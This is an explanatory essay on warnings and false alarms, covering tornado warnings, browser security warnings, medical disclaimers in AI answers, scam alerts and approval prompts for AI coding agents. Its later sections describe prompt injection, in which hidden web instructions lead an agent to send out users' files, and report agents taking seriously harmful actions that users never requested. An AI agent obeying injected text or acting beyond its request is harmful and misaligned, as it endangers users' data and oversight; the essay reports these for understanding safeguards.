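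Students who got the most false alarms made the worst decisions and trusted the forecasts least, which is a cry-wolf effect. But raising the cut-off for the advice from 20% to 30% did not significantly change decisions, trust or willingness to follow the advice. Adding the probability to the 20% advice improved decisions and made students follow it more. LeClerc concludes that including the probability is a better way to get people to follow advice than reducing false alarms.

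That conclusion is right for this game, but the differences in false alarms were small. Moving the cut-off from 20% to 30% lowered the false alarm ratio only from 64% to 60%, which students could hardly have noticed in 60 days. Even the two extremes differed by only 15 points. The game does not show what would happen if a service cut its false alarms from three in four warnings to one in four.

In the last row of the table, anyone who followed the 40% advice exactly would have paid $1,138 a day, because the advice left out 11 of the 18 freezing nights. The students who got this advice did much better by also salting on other nights, and those who saw the probability came close to the best results in the experiment. A person who can see the probability can partly correct a cut-off that is wrong for them.

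### Crying wolf about tornadoes

Real tornado warnings have a wider range of false alarm ratios and much more serious consequences. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that, other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. Where the false alarm ratio was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between areas, they expected 12% to 29% more deaths and 14% to 32% more injuries.

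Longer notice reduced casualties by about as much as false alarms increased them, so Simmons and Sutter calculated that the Weather Service could not save lives by issuing warnings more or less readily. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported in 2017 that forecasters had since begun requiring stronger evidence before issuing a warning, which meant fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes and less time to take cover. By the economists' estimates, that change should have made little difference to the number of deaths.

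Casualty figures do not show why people died. Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, studied how people judge and respond to warnings by matching a large regional survey to the Weather Service's records of warnings and tornadoes. People's sense of how accurate the warnings were depended partly on the actual record in their area. Those who thought the warnings inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less, and people with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter in response to a hypothetical warning. Both false alarms and missed tornadoes damaged trust, so issuing fewer warnings may not increase it.

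Trainor and colleagues surveyed people within a month of a real warning about what they had done in response. The higher a county's official false alarm ratio, the less likely its residents were to have taken protective action. The researchers estimated that a ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting. For example, if half of the people in one county acted, about 45% would act in a county with a ratio ten points higher.

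Lim and colleagues found no evidence that frequent false alarms make people less likely to act on tornado warnings. In the summer of 2016 they surveyed more than 4,000 adults in 12 southeastern states, where tornadoes are especially deadly, and looked up the false alarm ratio for each person's county. The ratio averaged about 87%, but respondents guessed 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual ratios. Neither the actual ratio nor the number of warnings in a county predicted whether people had acted on a warning. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to have acted.

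After a false alarm, Lim and colleagues' respondents mostly reported relief and gratitude, and no more anger than during the warning itself. While 58% said a false alarm would make them more likely to listen to the next warning and follow its directions, 44% said it would make them more critical, and 55% said they would look for more information before acting. The same person can have both reactions. Nautilus reports that after a series of false sirens in Carnation, Washington, one resident said she would feel panic if the siren sounded again, but would wait to find out whether it was real. A survey would probably count her as someone who takes sirens seriously, though the delay could kill her in a real emergency.

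### Why the tornado studies disagree

Chance is not a good explanation for the difference between the two studies' results. In Lim and colleagues' data, when the false alarm ratio was ten points higher, the odds of acting were an estimated 3% lower to 15% higher in one pair of surveys, and 6% lower to 13% higher in the other. Both ranges exclude the 18% drop that Trainor and colleagues estimated.

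The surveys differed in ways that could matter more. Trainor and colleagues interviewed people soon after a warning, when they could still remember it well. Lim and colleagues asked about past tornadoes, and mistaken memories would hide a real effect. Their data also had less variation, because 30% of their respondents lived in counties where every warning in five years had been a false alarm. If people pay less attention once most warnings are wrong, they may respond much the same way whether 85% or 100% of their county's warnings are false alarms.

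Acting on warnings may lead people to believe that false alarms are common, which could explain the odd link between the two. Someone who goes to the cellar at every warning knows how often nothing happened, while someone who ignores warnings has little reason to keep count.

Lim and colleagues' other results are closer than their headline result to those of Ripberger and colleagues. People who thought the alerts were accurate were more likely to have acted. But respondents' answers about accuracy and false alarms were almost unrelated, so they did not see the two as opposites. A person can remember many warnings without a tornado and still think forecasters are doing a good job.

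A lack of shelter may also explain some deaths attributed to false alarms. Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, interviewed 23 survivors of two tornadoes that struck southern Georgia on the same day in January 2017. Forecasters had issued more than 25 tornado warnings for the region that day. The tornadoes killed 16 people, 11 of them in two manufactured-home parks without storm shelters. The survivors had kept track of the threat and tried to respond, but many had nowhere safe to go. Those who died may have behaved differently. Still, if false alarms are more common in places with flimsy housing, casualty statistics could make deaths caused by the housing look like the result of false alarms. Simmons and Sutter adjusted for other differences between areas, but such adjustments are rarely complete.

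Together, these studies make it likely that false alarms do some harm, mostly by reducing trust, but less than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests. People can forgive a warning they think was reasonable. LeClerc cites field research in which most people who had evacuated for a hurricane that never arrived said they would evacuate again, and another study in which users tolerated false alarms better if they could see the cause.

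### Alarms that people know to be unreliable

In laboratory experiments on alarms, people tend to respond in proportion to how reliable they think the alarm is, a pattern known as probability matching. A person who knows that an alarm is right 40% of the time will respond to about 40% of the alarms. Lim and colleagues cite a 1995 study by James Bliss that found this pattern. LeClerc cites other experiments in which people responded to all of the alarms or none of them, or responded more slowly to less reliable alarms.

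Matching, or following advice only as often as it tends to be right, is usually worse than a consistent rule. For example, the road-salting advice that began at 30% was right on 12 of 30 nights, or 40% of the time. A student who always follows it pays $1,000 for each recommendation. One who always ignores it pays $5,000 on 40% of those nights, an average of $2,000. A student who follows 40% of the recommendations at random pays an average of 0.4 × $1,000 + 0.6 × $2,000, or $1,600. This student gains nothing by varying their response, because the advice is no more likely to be right on the nights they follow it than on the nights they ignore it.

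Graded alarms have several levels, such as "possible" and "likely", each with a different chance of being right. The argument for them is that people can only vary their response usefully if the alarms differ. The students' 60 nights divide up as follows.

| Chance of freezing | Nights | Nights that froze |
|---|---|---|
| 40% or more | 15 | 7 |
| 30–39% | 15 | 5 |
| 20–29% | 15 | 4 |
| 10–19% | 11 | 2 |
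| Under 10% | 4 | 0 |

A yes-or-no alarm set at 20% would give the same warning on 45 nights. That suits a town with a $5,000 penalty, which should salt on all of them. A town with a $2,500 penalty should salt only when the chance is at least 40%, which is on 15 nights. If it also salted on the other 30, it would spend $30,000 on salt to avoid nine penalties worth $22,500. An alarm set at 40% would suit the second town, but the first would pay $45,000 in penalties to save $30,000 on salt. A graded alarm works for both towns if each knows what the levels mean.

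Graded alarms can also help people who have other work to do. In 1988 Robert Sorkin and colleagues tested them on people who had to track a target while monitoring a second display. The alarms helped them divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their effort. For example, someone who is typing can finish a sentence before checking a "possible" alarm but should check a "likely" one immediately.

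People can easily start to ignore the low levels of a graded warning. In the United States, forecasters can add a "tornado possible" tag to a severe thunderstorm warning, but the tag had little influence on how people saw the risk, according to *Tornadoes Without Warning*.

### The hurricane cone

The US National Hurricane Center's well-known forecast cone shows where the centre of a storm will probably travel over the next few days. Forecasters set the cone's width so that it would contain about two-thirds of their recent forecast errors. It widens because forecasts for later days are less accurate.

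Many people read a storm's forecast cone as a map of the danger and conclude that they are safe if they are outside it. But the storm's centre strays outside the cone about a third of the time, and wind, rain and flooding can reach far beyond the centre. Other people think the storm will grow as the cone widens. Both readings are reasonable, since shading on a weather map normally shows where the weather will be. Like a cut-off on a risk score, the cone's edge separates houses that face nearly the same risk.

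In 2024 the Hurricane Center began testing a version of its forecast cone graphic that also colours inland areas under a storm watch or warning. Residents can see the official warning for their county, which matters more to most people than the path of the storm's centre. The cone still marks only the likely track, so people who look at its shape alone can make the same mistakes as before.

### Warnings that describe the damage

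Impact-based weather warnings describe the expected damage and what people should do about it, so the public does not have to work out what 60-mile-an-hour winds will do. The UK's Met Office chooses the colour of its warnings from a grid of likelihood and impact. A yellow warning can mean that minor disruption is likely or that severe disruption is possible but unlikely. Amber and red stand for more serious combinations.

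A warning colour that combines likelihood and impact reflects how much harm the weather could do, which a probability leaves out. But readers can't tell from the colour alone how likely the event is or how bad it would be, so the Met Office prints the grid of likelihood and impact with the warning and marks the square that applies. Someone who sees only "yellow" on a phone can't tell whether it means a slow drive home or a small chance of a flooded house.

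Five forecast offices in the Midwestern United States began testing impact-based tornado warnings in April 2012. For the worst storms, they could use phrases such as "complete destruction of entire neighborhoods likely", which Demuth and colleagues quote from news coverage. The main purpose was to distinguish the few violent tornadoes from the rest. In federal storm records for 2014 to 2023, tornadoes in the top three of the six strength categories made up less than 2.5% of all tornadoes but caused 76.5% of the deaths. Forecasters can now declare a "tornado emergency" in the most dangerous cases. They can also tag a thunderstorm warning as "destructive", which automatically sends an alert to phones in the area.

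Forecasters can save the strongest wording for the cases that need it, but ordinary warnings may then seem less serious. A family that has heard of tornado emergencies could decide not to go to the cellar for an ordinary tornado warning. Similarly, a phone user who is used to red scam warnings could take an amber one less seriously.

### From storms to classifiers

Some of these findings should apply to AI products without much change. Advice is more persuasive when it includes the probability, and people can judge a low probability more easily when they also see the threshold at which experts usually act. A company that shows a scam warning at 20% could display both the probability and the threshold, and explain why the threshold is low. There is good reason to use more than one threshold when errors have different consequences for different users, such as a teacher deciding whether to talk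 to a student and a hearing board deciding on a penalty. A company that reduces false alarms to gain trust should also consider the trust it loses when it misses cases.

Other findings depend on conditions that classifiers lack. The students in the road-salting game learned every night whether they had been right, and forecasters use the same kind of feedback to keep their probabilities calibrated. Teachers and developers of AI-text detectors rarely learn for certain who wrote an essay, so they can't correct themselves this way. A forecaster's probability for one town on one night also includes the base rate, which a detector's score leaves out.

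People also have different grounds for trusting weather warnings and commercial detectors. The Weather Service is a public agency with no product to sell, and anyone can check its warnings against its records. The companies behind commercial detectors choose their cut-offs privately. LeClerc's students never fully regained their trust after a bad start, which suggests that developers who release a weak detector and plan to improve it later may not fully regain users' trust.

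The largest difference between tornado warnings and detector flags on students' work is who suffers from a false alarm. Sheltering from a tornado warning that is right one time in four makes sense for anyone who thinks being caught unprepared is at least three times as bad as wasting half an hour in the cellar, and nearly everyone does. The person who shelters loses that time and, according to Lim and colleagues, mostly feels relieved. When a teacher acts on a false flag, the student faces an accusation and the teacher is unaffected. For a teacher who thinks a wrongful report is 19 times as bad as a missed case, the highest acceptable false alarm ratio is 5%. Evidence that the public tolerates a ratio of 75% for tornadoes therefore does not justify using a detector with a ratio anywhere near that.

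Scam warnings are closer to weather warnings because the same person who may miss or delay a call after a false alarm can avoid a much larger loss by hanging up on a scammer. Unlike a storm, though, a scammer can adapt to the warning by noticing the person's hesitation, offering an explanation and trying another number.

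## Warnings that AI products show their users

Many warnings in AI products appear whether or not there are signs of a problem. Chat assistants usually carry a permanent line near the text box, such as "can make mistakes", and the same line appears below correct and dangerous answers. Other warnings depend on the case, such as an alert that a classifier triggers during a suspicious phone call. Some labels mark a whole type of content or feature. AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites, also show approval prompts.

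### The line under every answer

A permanent notice can remind people to check the answers that matter to them, but it can't show them which answers are wrong. Suppose that 5% of an assistant's 1,000 answers about medicines are wrong. The notice appears on all 50 wrong answers and all 950 right ones, so seeing it doesn't change the 5% chance that an answer is wrong.

A notice that appears on every answer has a sensitivity of 100% and a false positive rate of 100%. Equal rates cancel out in the formula for positive predictive value, so a notice that appears on a random half of the answers provides no more information about any one of them than a notice that appears on all of them.

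*Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* (2025) reports a test in which researchers gave both models ten invented eye emergencies many times and counted the potentially harmful answers. Some answers included a statement that the AI was not a physician or could not give a diagnosis. For DeepSeek R1, the share of answers with such a statement was almost unrelated to the share that were harmful, so a patient who took more care whenever the statement appeared would have gained very little.

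### Medical disclaimers

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measures how often AI models add medical disclaimers to their answers. The researchers took 500 health questions from common internet searches and 1,500 medical images, and sent each one three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

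The share of answers to health questions that included a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, included no disclaimers.

The starting figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its disclaimers were already uneven, appearing in 81% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of its answers about medicines and their interactions, where a mistake can also do serious harm.

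Sharma and colleagues report that the share of AI answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure does not match the rates they give for each model, which have a simple average of about 10%. Three of the four 2025 models were at or near zero, but Gemini 2.0 Flash added a disclaimer to 27% of its answers about mammograms, 69% about chest X-rays and 26% about skin.

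The definition matters even more, because Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026), a study from the Charité hospital in Berlin, did count it. On one day in July 2025, the researchers sent 227 real patients' questions to four models. They rated the 908 answers on a five-step scale, from no caution to urgent advice to get help. Of these answers, 97% recommended seeing a professional, at least if the symptoms persisted or got worse. Another AI model did most of the rating, and its agreement with two doctors ranged from moderate to substantial, but the gap between 1% and 97% is far too large for rating errors to explain.

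Two other studies show that a model's disclaimer rate also depends on the question:

- *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested questions about hip X-rays in cerebral palsy. GPT-4o added an explicit disclaimer to 96.9% of its answers, although Sharma and colleagues had found hardly any in the late-2024 versions of the same model when they asked about mammograms.
- *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models on low back pain. Disclaimers appeared in 83% of the answers to written questions but in only 28% of the answers that involved an image. ChatGPT 5 Plus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet gave none on the image questions.

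AI answers therefore still contain medical cautions. The sentence "I am not a doctor" has become rare in some settings, but advice to see a doctor was nearly universal in the Berlin test. This advice is usually more useful than the disclaimer because it gives the patient something to do. When it appears on nearly every answer, however, it has the same weakness as the permanent line. Three of the four models in the Berlin study usually explicitly advised seeing a doctor even when two human raters had judged the symptoms suitable for self-care.

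The models did distinguish the most urgent questions in one respect, by shifting their advice from "make an appointment" towards "go to the emergency department now". A patient with chest pain needs that distinction. A developer could measure it as with any classifier, by counting how many urgent cases and how many mild ones got the urgent wording.

Sharma and colleagues recommend putting a disclaimer on every medical answer and adapting disclaimers to the seriousness of the case. The second proposal is much better than the first, because if every answer carries a caution, only differences between the cautions can help the patient.

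A disclaimer's placement matters too. Google says that the AI-written summaries above its search results will tell people when to seek expert advice, but *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, by Andrew Gregory of the Guardian, reports that the company plays down its warnings that the medical advice may be wrong. Counts like those above do not capture this because they treat a sentence in small print the same as one at the top of the screen. They also do not show what patients did after reading the answers.

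### Where a permanent notice helps

A permanent notice describes the tool, so it can help with decisions about the tool, such as whether to use it or which of several to choose.

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) built a small market of ten AI systems, some of them poor, for *When Life Gives You AI*. In each round, participants got a task, such as deciding whether a hotel review was fake, and could do it themselves or hand it to one of the systems. One group had no information about the systems, and another could see each system's accuracy.

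People who saw the accuracy figures avoided the poor systems at high rates and did significantly better. They did not hand over more tasks, but they chose better systems for the tasks they did hand over. The figures helped less when most of the available systems were poor. In that market, a third group saw both the accuracy of each system and the quality of the data behind it. They also avoided the poor systems, but they handed over only about 58% of their decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and earned about a fifth less than they could have.

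Behzad and colleagues' income experiment seems to conflict with this, because telling people that the AI was right 80% of the time hardly improved their judgements. But they had only one AI system and had to decide case by case whether to follow it. An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case, so it helps people choose between tools but is of little use for deciding which answers to trust.

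A permanent notice can also state the error rate, if the developer has measured it on some type of question. The usual wording, "can make mistakes", is true of an assistant that is wrong once in 20 answers and of one that is wrong once in 2,000. A person who checks every answer from the first assistant will find a mistake about every 20 answers, which may make checking worthwhile for answers about doses and deadlines. Few people would keep checking the second for long.

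The notice should also be short. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) condensed the usual long report on an AI system's risks and benefits into one page. In the study, 235 people, including members of the American public, each wrote an email for or against adopting a system, using either the card or the full report. Those with the card finished faster and wrote better emails. This task is much more like deciding whether a school should buy a system than deciding whether to believe its latest answer.

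### Labels on AI-made pictures, sound and text

The European Union's AI Act requires explicit labels on AI-generated content. A label may appear because the person who uploaded an item declared it AI-generated, because the file contains a record of its origin, or because a classifier flagged it. The viewer sees a short tag and has to decide what to do about it.

An AI label describes how an item was made, not whether it is accurate. An AI-drawn diagram of the heart can be correct, for example. Still, people seem to judge labelled items more harshly. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* cites research in which people were more critical of medical advice with an AI label than of identical advice from a human expert. If the advice is good, the label leaves readers worse informed.

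Labels don't always have an effect. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 people to mark the parts of voice recordings that they suspected were synthetic. Some recordings were genuine, some wholly synthetic and some a mixture. The researchers also varied three cues that might affect trust, including a label about the recording's origin. None of the cues had a clear overall effect on how well people spotted synthetic speech, though a sample of 47 could easily miss a modest effect. More worryingly, people did worse than chance on wholly synthetic recordings, so a listener who doubts a label is unlikely to be able to check it by ear.

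Labels can also change how people see items that have none. Suppose a feed contains 1,000 pictures, of which 300 are AI-made, and half of those 300 carry a label. Of the 850 pictures without a label, 150 are AI-made, or 18%, compared with 30% of the whole feed. It is therefore reasonable to think that a picture without a label is more likely to be a photograph than a picture chosen at random from the feed.

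Now suppose that 20 of the 300 AI-made pictures are meant to deceive, and that the people behind them made sure they had no label. These 20 make up 2.4% of the 850 unlabeled pictures, compared with 2% of the whole feed. An unlabeled picture is therefore more likely than a picture from the feed as a whole to be a photograph, but also slightly more likely to be a deliberate fake. Someone who relaxes when there is no label makes the same kind of omission error as Skitka's students in the simulated cockpit.

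Wider labelling would not remove this problem. If labels covered 90% of the AI-made pictures, only 30 of the 730 unlabelled pictures (4%) would be AI-made. Viewers would have good reason to trust unlabelled pictures, which would help anyone trying to deceive them with one. A platform can reduce the danger by saying that it labels only the AI-made items it knows about.

### Alerts about one call or one image

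Scam and deepfake alerts come from a classifier that has examined the user's specific case. For example, Google began testing its Scam Detection feature on Pixel phones in November 2024. An AI model on the phone checked calls in progress for patterns typical of fraud, such as a supposed bank employee asking for an urgent transfer. If it found them, the phone made a sound, vibrated and showed a warning so that the user could hang up.

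A scam-call alert is informative if scams are more likely than genuine calls to trigger it, but most of its alerts can still be false. In a hypothetical example, a phone user gets ten calls a day, one in 200 of them a scam, and a classifier catches 80% of scams and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls. The user would get a false alert about every ten days and a correct one about every 25 days, so about 29% of alerts would be correct.

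An alert that is right 29% of the time is still a good reason to hang up and ring the bank, since 29% is far above the 5% threshold worked out earlier for the phone user. But the user gets about five false alerts for every two correct ones, and often never learns which were which. The user may remember the embarrassment of hanging up on the real bank, but has no loss to notice when an alert prevents a fraud.

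The classifier also misses one scam in five, or about one every 100 days, and the user may take the lack of a warning as a sign that the call is safe. A permanent notice avoids this problem because it is always shown.

Someone warned about a suspicious call can ring the bank's published number, but there is often no number to ring about a suspected deepfake of a politician. The viewer can look for another source or refrain from sharing the video. People tend to believe a verdict of "real" more readily than one of "fake", so a classifier that also labels images as genuine may do more harm when it misses a fake than one that only flags suspected fakes.

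### Notices to parents about a child's distress

Unlike the other warnings, a notice to a parent goes to someone who did not see what triggered it. OpenAI introduced these alerts in September 2025 for parents who link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. If its systems detect signs that a teenager may be at risk of harm, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case, and the company contacts the parents if the reviewers see signs of acute distress. OpenAI acknowledged that it would sometimes raise false alarms, but considered that better than staying silent.

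Human review matters because acute distress is rare in any one month, so even a good classifier produces mostly false flags. Suppose that 20 of 10,000 teenagers are in acute distress, and that the classifier flags 14 of them and 50 of the others. Then 22% of its flags are correct. If reviewers forward 13 of the 14 correct flags and 10 of the 50 wrong ones, 57% of the notices that reach parents are correct. The reviewers miss one teenager in distress whom the classifier had flagged, but they spare 40 families a false alarm.

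Parents need to know roughly which of those percentages applies to them. A parent who takes the notice as a diagnosis may panic or get angry and make matters worse, and one who takes it as a computer error may do nothing. At 57%, or even at 22%, the sensible first step is to talk to the child, which does little harm if the alarm was false. Still, a teenager may stop confiding in the chatbot, the parent or both after a false alarm.

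Some products still detect distress unreliably. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports on a study in which physicians examined when OpenAI's health assistant directed users to the American suicide and crisis line. The alerts sometimes appeared in low-risk scenarios and sometimes did not appear when users described specific plans for self-harm. Alerts to users and alerts to parents both depend on telling these situations apart.

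### What browsers learned first

Web browsers have warned people about dangerous sites for much longer than AI products have warned people about anything, and researchers have measured the results on millions of real decisions. Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded what users of Chrome and Firefox did after more than 25 million warnings in May and June 2013. They looked at three kinds:

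- **Malware:** the site may install harmful software.
- **Phishing:** the site may imitate a real one to steal passwords.
- **SSL:** the browser can't confirm that the connection to the site is private.

The click-through rate is the share of warnings that people dismissed in order to carry on to the site.

| Warning | Click-through in Firefox | Click-through in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
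| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| SSL | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Largely because of laboratory studies, security experts had thought that people ignored almost all browser security warnings. In one study, 55% to 100% of participants clicked through SSL warnings, depending on the browser and the site. When other researchers repeated that experiment, more than 40% of participants said being in a laboratory had influenced them. At home, most people heeded malware and phishing warnings.

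People were much more willing to ignore SSL warnings than malware and phishing warnings, which are almost always correct. SSL warnings are much less reliable because the browser usually can't tell whether an attacker is intercepting the connection or somebody set up a server badly. The results fit the idea that people learn how far to trust each kind of warning, but they don't prove it, since the warnings also looked different.

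The gap between the two browsers on SSL warnings is harder to explain. Firefox users had to click three times to continue and Chrome users only once, but Akhawe and Felt doubt that the number of clicks was the reason. Chrome's malware and phishing warnings needed more clicks than Firefox's, and people still ignored them more often. Another possible reason is that Firefox could remember a user's decision to trust a site, while Chrome asked again on every visit. Someone who turns back from one site and visits a second site nine times despite the warning would have a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox, which warns twice, and 90% in Chrome, which warns ten times. A company that measures how people respond to its warnings therefore has to decide whether to count warnings or people when it calculates the rate.

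### Safer choices without better understanding

Google then redesigned the Chrome warning to help people understand the danger, or at least act safely. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) describes the new version, which replaced a technical paragraph about security certificates with the heading "Your connection is not private" and one short sentence about attackers who might steal passwords, messages or credit card details.

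They also changed the layout. The old warning made the safe and unsafe choices equally prominent. The new one had a bright blue button for going back and hid the link to the site behind the word "Advanced". Felt and colleagues call this opinionated design, because the layout promotes one choice. To separate the effects of wording and layout, they showed four versions to a small share of users of Chrome's test releases, with more than 4,000 warnings for each version.

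| Words | Layout | Share who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

The new words alone made almost no difference, but the new layout nearly doubled the share of people who turned back. After Google released the grey version to everyone, that share rose from 37% to 62% and was still 61% several months later, so novelty can't fully explain the increase.

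Understanding hardly improved with the new wording. In a survey with more than 7,500 responses, Felt and colleagues asked whether someone who ignored the warning while checking email might get malware or have their email read by a hacker. The correct answer was that a hacker might read the email, and 49% chose it with the new wording, compared with 38% with the old. People would have done about as well by guessing. When the warning concerned a bank's website, only 18% gave the correct answer, that a hacker might see bank statements, while 65% thought a hacker might see everything on the list, including documents on their computer. People realised that the danger was greater on a banking site than on a film site, whichever wording they saw.

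Opinionated design suits warnings that nearly everyone should respond to in the same way, as does a label without a number. In an AI-text detector, a large blue "Report this student" button would probably increase the number of reports without making teachers any better at judging essays. The benefit of opinionated browser warnings is also hard to measure exactly, because Felt and colleagues could not tell which warnings concerned real attacks, and some of the people who turned back gave up a harmless site.

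### Seeing the same warning again

Users decided how to respond to half of Chrome's SSL warnings within about two seconds. They can decide that quickly because they have stopped reading the warnings. Habituation is a decline in attention to a warning caused by seeing it many times. Unlike the cry-wolf effect, it does not depend on false alarms, so even a warning that is always right can cause it.

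Habituation, the weakening of people's response to a repeated warning, starts very early. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues scanned people's brains while they looked at warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply the second time a warning appeared and kept falling after that. In related work, Anderson, Vance and colleagues conclude that habituation is a natural result of how the brain works, not a sign of laziness or carelessness.

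Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, studied the effect in daily life. They told students that the study was about how people rank apps, and asked them to install and rank three a day on their own phones for three weeks. The apps came from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app would be able to do. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions that they should always refuse, including permission to charge purchases to their credit card.

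At the start, students turned down 87% of the apps that asked for one of the four permissions. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design turned down 55%, while those whose warning changed its appearance each time, for example with a new colour or an animation, turned down 76%.

The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings per weekday on average, and more than a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission. The students knew what to look for, and the researchers had told them that they might lose course credit if they reviewed too many dangerous apps. They still read the warnings less and less. A night without warnings partly restored their attention, so showing fewer warnings would help too.

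Changing a warning's design gives people a reason to look, but they learn nothing new if the content is always the same. Three weeks is too short to show whether people eventually get used to the changes. Companies also standardise their labels to make them recognisable, which conflicts with changing the design.

### Labels on risky features

In February 2026, OpenAI standardised an "Elevated Risk" label for certain features in ChatGPT, its web browser Atlas and its coding agent Codex (*Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT*, 2026). These features mostly connect the AI system to the internet or to the user's other apps. The main danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document and the AI system follows them, perhaps sending the user's private files to the attacker.

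OpenAI applies its "Elevated Risk" label according to the type of feature, without using a classifier. A developer who opens the Codex setting for internet access sees the label with an explanation of what will change, what could go wrong and when access is appropriate. OpenAI's help page *Elevated Risk labels* explains that a labeled feature carries risks that the industry's protections don't yet fully address, and advises people to turn it on only if they understand those risks and are comfortable with them. The company plans to remove the label from a feature once it judges that the risk has fallen far enough.

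This notice is permanent, but it appears when the user is deciding about the whole feature, which is when such notices can help. It does not help later, when the agent opens a particular web page that may contain hidden instructions. Like "high risk", the word "elevated" does not indicate how likely an attack is to succeed or what the risk is elevated above.

Published tests show that one warning label can cover different levels of risk. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a testing company, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each on several coding agents. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the agent had full access, and 5.8% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Neither figure is the chance that a user will come to harm, because the tests consisted of deliberate attacks and most web pages contain none. Anthropic, which competes with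 OpenAI, commissioned the tests, and OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer soon afterwards.

OpenAI gives no figures in its announcement or on its help page for how many people turn a feature on after seeing the label, or how many change their minds. It also offers Lockdown Mode, which does not depend on users paying attention to a label. The mode disables or limits live web access and other connected features, so an attacker has fewer ways to get data out. OpenAI extended it from organisations to personal accounts in June 2026, but considers it unnecessary for most users.

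### Agents that ask permission

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or reject one action before an agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before every file write and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

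Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove they were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. But a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

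Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study to find out whether people were reading the prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no files of their own to lose. The browser research suggests that people take more risks in such settings, so the rate for developers at work may well be higher than 13.6%. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the decline during a session, because it was the same at the beginning as at the end. Vance and colleagues' students also showed a similar decline, though over three weeks.

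In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier checks each action an AI agent tries to take and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The agent then usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the ordinary permission prompts return. Anthropic made auto mode the default for individual and small-team subscribers in August 2026, and in October announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps.

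In the test, auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. It caught 800 that the testers had approved and missed six that they had refused. Together they would have stopped 943, so the testers would have added less than one percentage point to the classifier's result. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same test, so the comparison is incomplete. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, the classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions.

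Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Anthropic re-examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged. In 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users were not randomly assigned to the two modes, and those with riskier work may have preferred to approve each step themselves.

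The classifier still missed 11% of the planted commands, and users in auto mode get no prompt for those. Approval prompts gave people a chance to catch such commands, but by the fiftieth prompt only about one person in 20 used that chance.

Users were far more critical of Claude Code's plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of them. Plans come up less often than commands, and users who know what they want can judge a plan without knowing what each command does. Many of the rejections were probably about what the user wanted and not about safety, so the 39% can't be compared directly with the 3% of commands that users rejected. The rejections do show that the same users would read and refuse when the question was worth their time. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

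## How to design and test a warning

A warning protects people only if it changes what they do, so its designers should start from the decision users face and choose the cut-off and wording to fit it. For example, a company that runs a messaging app might use a classifier to estimate the chance that a message from a stranger is a scam. The company wants to alert users without teaching them to ignore the alerts.

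### Two decisions

The company decides whether to interrupt the user, and the user decides what to do about the message. The company has seen the same wording in thousands of other messages, but only the user knows whether she has an account at the bank that supposedly wrote to her.

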